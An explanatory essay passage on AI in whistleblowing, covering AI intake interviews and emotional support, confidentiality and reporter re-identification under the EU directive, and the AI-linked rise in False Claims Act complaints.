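Emotional support may affect how much people disclose. Liu and colleagues cite research in which emergency callers who received little support took questions as a challenge and resisted answering. Callers also became frustrated when questions seemed to delay help. An AI interviewer that asks for the date, the place and the witnesses in quick succession could have the same effect on a frightened employee.

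AI might also offer more emotional support than a tired dispatcher. The researchers trained a language model on the conversations, and about 4.5% of its messages contained emotional support, compared with 3.0% of the dispatchers' messages. In one example, a man reported that a stranger had grabbed his wife's hand in a library. The dispatcher thanked him and asked how long ago it had happened. The model's reply began with an apology, followed by a request for the time and the library's location. But 17 students, not people making reports, judged a sample of the replies, and the study did not test whether anyone would disclose more to the model. The study used Llama 2, which is now very old, so current models could perform quite differently.

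In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign people to a form or an AI interview, with a human available to anyone who asked. They would count how many people finished, how many reports led to action, and how many of the people who reported were later identified by their employer. The last count is essential because an interview could produce excellent reports by persuading people to reveal details that identify them.

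### Who can read the report, and who can work out its author

EthicsPortal mainly objects that an AI interview or summary sends a confidential report to another company. The European directive lets only authorised staff know the reporter's identity, and EthicsPortal argues that an AI provider's engineers, who may be able to read what users send, are not authorised. It found that only Whistlelink named its AI providers.

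The objection is strongest against vendors that do not name the provider, because an employer can't check the safeguards of a company it can't identify. It is weaker as a case against all AI, because the European Union directive lets outside companies operate reporting channels if they meet the same confidentiality rules, and EthicsPortal itself relies on an outside hosting company. A vendor could also run the model on its own servers, which EthicsPortal accepts is possible for translation and categorisation.

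Even a perfectly secure system could expose the reporter through the questions it asks. NAVEX says that conversational AI can guide people through follow-up questions while maintaining their anonymity, but that requires more than leaving out a name. In the warehouse example, once the investigator asks about 3 March, the manager can work out who was on duty without seeing the report.

An AI interviewer should warn people before asking anything that might identify them, and let them skip the question. It should also show them its summary before anyone else reads it, since it might have changed "a colleague" to "a colleague on the night shift". The directive already lets people who report by telephone check, correct and sign a transcript or the minutes of the call. It also calls for the staff handling the report to prepare that transcript, so an employer that relies on an unchecked AI version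 may be breaking the rules.

### AI and the rise in fraud complaints

People can also use AI to supply the detail that a legal complaint requires. Private parties filed 1,297 complaints under the False Claims Act in 2025, up 32% from the previous record of 980 in 2024. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, reports that lawyers attribute the rise partly to AI. Nearly half of the complaints since 2024 came from *data miners*, outsiders who search public data for signs of fraud.

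Scott Marrah, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told Bantz that complaints that used to be a paragraph long now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, which he takes as a clear sign of AI assistance. But nobody has counted how many complaints involved AI, and most of the lawyers in the article defend companies against such claims, so they are likely to notice the weak ones.

Some of the detail is misleading. One of Marrah's clients received a subpoena because government analysts had misread data that made the company look unusual. The government accepted the explanation, but the company still had to deal with the subpoena. Data miners may be less willing to drop a case, because they can continue without the government and could receive a share of any settlement.

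The particularity rule now affects insiders and data miners very differently. A data miner has no boss who might retaliate, so they can add another ten pages at almost no risk. An employee may know one decisive fact but be afraid to state it because only three people could know it. If government lawyers treated length as a sign of quality, they would favour the person who had taken less risk and might know less.

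In April 2026, the Justice Department began inviting data miners to explain how they find suspected fraud, and it wants to work with those whose methods are sophisticated and reliable. The quality of the method is a better test than the length of a submission, much as a working demonstration is a better test of a bug report than good prose. This test does not help an employee who has no dataset but could tell an investigator which invoice to look for.
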